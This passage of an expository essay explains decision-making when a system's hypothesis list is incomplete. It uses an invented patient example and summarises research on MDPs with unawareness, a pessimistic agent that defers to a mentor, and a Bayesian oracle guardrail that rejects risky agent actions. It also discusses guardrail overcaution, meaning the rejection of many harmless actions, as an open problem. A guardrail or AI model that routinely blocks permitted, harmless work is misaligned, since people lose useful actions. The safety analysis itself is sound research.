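Suppose the clinic can say only that d is between 0.5 and 0.9. If u is 0.3, the trial is worth between 67.1 and 71.9, compared with 67 for referral and 62.5 for treating without a stopping rule. The trial is the best option over quite a wide range of u:

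| Chance of noticing failure in time (d) | Trial is best if u is between |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 and 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 and 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.48 |

If u could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Lowest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for A without a stopping rule | 55 | 13.2 |
| Treatment trial | 61.8 | 4.2 |
| Refer | 66 | 15 |

The trial is never more than 4.2 points worse than the best plan, so it is the minimax regret choice by a wide margin. Referring the patient is still the maxmin choice, and the trial would replace it only if the clinic could guarantee that d was at least about 0.76.

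The trial does well because its first step is mostly reversible. If the first few doses did lasting damage, and stopping in time saved only 10 points instead of 40, the trial's largest regret would be 10.2, compared with 11 for treating without a stopping rule. The trial would hardly be worth running. When a system suspects that its list of hypotheses is incomplete, it should prefer first steps that it can undo, and spend resources on monitoring that would show whether they are failing.

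A stopping rule also doesn't require a likelihood for U. The doctor only has to see that the patient isn't getting better, which she can do without knowing why. The clinic could estimate d from past treatments that failed, whatever the cause, although some unlisted diseases may progress less visibly than listed ones.

The doctor should fix the rule in advance, because a system that treats its list as complete will attribute any failure to something on the list. Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the treatment for A works in 95% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. If the treatment fails, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 0.67. The system then switches to treating for B, which gives a patient with U a second wrong treatment.

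### Searching for actions nobody has thought of

A system may also be unaware of the best action. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies a decision maker who knows only some of the states and actions but realises there may be others. It adds an "explore" action, which may reveal a new action. For a doctor, exploring might mean searching the medical literature for other treatments.

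The chance of success may change as the search goes on. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out. Someone looking for a proof may become less hopeful, because repeated failure suggests that none exists. Halpern and colleagues write D(j, t) for the chance of finding a new action on attempt t, after t − 1 failures, if j actions are still undiscovered.

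The decision maker can learn to act almost optimally if the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee that she will. The table shows, for three examples of D, the chance that one missing action is still undiscovered.

| Chance of success on attempt t | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
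| Always 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1 ÷ (t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 ÷ (t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.005% |

In the last row, the search fails at least half the time even if it goes on forever. This holds even if the decision maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth. Even when the sum is infinite, learning can take exponentially long if the sum grows extremely slowly.

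When the sum is infinite, the URMAX algorithm works even if the number of states and actions is unknown. It calculates how many times it must explore in each state to be almost certain of finding a missing action, and stops exploring there after that many tries. With a single state, a constant 5% chance of discovery and an overall error allowance of 5%, it explores 88 times. But the calculation requires D, and a designer may find it as hard to estimate how discoverable an unknown treatment is as to estimate the probability of an unknown disease.

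Halpern and colleagues say that unknown states cause fewer problems than unknown actions. In a Markov decision process, the decision maker always knows which state she is in, so she notices when an action leads to a new state and can start trying the actions she knows. But a doctor has to infer the disease, and an unlisted disease can look like disease A throughout.

The algorithm is also optimistic. It assumes that anything it hasn't tried enough times will bring the highest possible reward, so it keeps trying new things. That suits video games, where a player can start again. The guarantee offers little protection in medicine, because it compares performance with what a policy can achieve from the worst starting state. If death is a possible state, no policy can achieve anything from there, so even a policy that kills the patient meets the standard.

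### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter take the opposite approach, with an agent that assumes the worst about anything new and can ask a mentor for help. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. At each step, it does the following:

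1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by probability and takes the top ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest. That lowest reward is its pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
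5. If the mentor's value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

Applying the second and third steps to the invented patient shows how β works. Suppose the probabilities are 0.855 for A, 0.095 for B and 0.05 for U.

| β | Models included | Worst value of treating for A | Worst value of referral | Choice |
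|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A | 90 | 70 | Treat for A |
| 0.90 | A and B | 40 | 70 | Refer |
| 0.99 | A, B and U | 10 | 60 | Refer |

A model either counts fully or not at all. With β at 0.90, B affects the choice as much as A does, although A is nine times as probable. The agent refers the patient because of B, before it has considered U.

The fourth and fifth steps let the agent learn about unfamiliar actions by watching the mentor take them. A purely pessimistic agent would avoid anything unfamiliar and never learn that some of it was harmless. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns twice as much, and the agent ends up choosing heads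 more than half the time.

These results don't establish how long the learning takes. In environments where a mistake can be permanent, no method can guarantee low regret compared with the best possible policy.

### Events that have never happened before

Their main safety result is that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designer doesn't need to describe the event, or even to have thought of it.

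The proof uses a trick. Take the true world-model and any event E that hasn't happened yet. Now imagine a twin of that model that makes the same predictions until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over its twin, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. As long as the top models include the twin, any policy that causes E immediately has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or asks the mentor if every option is worth zero. The guarantee is:

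chance that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (prior probability of the twin)

If the twin has a prior of one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires the top models to cover all but one ten-millionth of the agent's belief. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can help. If the evidence raises the true model's probability from 0.01 to nearly 1, its twin's probability rises by the same factor, to nearly 0.001, so β can be about a hundred times further from 1. But a designer who hasn't thought of E can't know the prior of its twin, so can't tell whether a given β is high enough.

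The twin also doesn't need a separate likelihood L for the unknown, as a catch-all does, because it has the same likelihood as the model it copies. The disease M, which is missing from the list and produces the same findings as A, is rather like a twin of A. The drawback is that the agent guards against a twin just as much when the findings fit A perfectly as when they fit badly.

For a clinic, the guarantee is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because trying a new cure is also an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not try one before the mentor does. It is too weak because doctors have often treated patients for A, so treating this patient for A is not unprecedented, even if the patient has U. The event "treating for A when the findings look like this" might be new, but the more detail an event needs, the lower the prior of its twin is likely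 to be, and the less protection a given β provides.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true world-model. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless for their ideal agent, because the set can contain every model that a computer could in principle run. But nobody can carry out the calculation with a set that large. A practical version would have to use a much smaller set, which might not include the true model.

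### A limit on the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics to build a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the chance of harm might be too high. The guardrail doesn't plan anything itself.

The problem is like that of a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the others' low estimates can outweigh the correct one. If it always uses the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the danger. Theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail ignores the very improbable ones. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

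The true theory will probably stay on the list, because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. For any δ, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times that prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

true chance of harm ≤ the highest chance of harm under any theory the guardrail has kept

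Suppose treating for A seriously harms 2% of patients with A, 10% of patients with B and 80% of patients with U. If U has a prior of 0.05 and the designer wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.0025. The table shows the results with and without U on the list.

| Probabilities | Average chance of harm | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.855, B 0.095, U 0.05 | 6.7% | 80% |
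| A 0.9, B 0.1 | 2.8% | 10% |

If the system accepts a risk of up to 15%, using the average would allow the treatment in both cases, while the guardrail would reject it only if U is on the list. If a patient has U but the guardrail's list omits it, the guardrail gives an upper limit of 10% when the true risk is 80%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. They illustrate this with a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, the same kind of setup in which an earlier system kept switching between false beliefs.

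One experiment tested the guardrail on an agent that chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. An action with too high a reward causes an explosion, which ends the game. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but collected little reward. With α near 1, it rejected almost nothing, and the agent often caused an explosion early. With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average chance of harm. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so the guarantee was meaningful only if α was below about 0.001, and at such low values the guardrail rejected almost everything.

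The test also shows why a limit on each action's risk may not be enough for a long plan. If every action has a 10% chance of killing the agent, the agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. With a limit that low, a guardrail that uses the highest estimate is likely to reject many harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor like Cohen and Hutter's could help by demonstrating which actions are safe.
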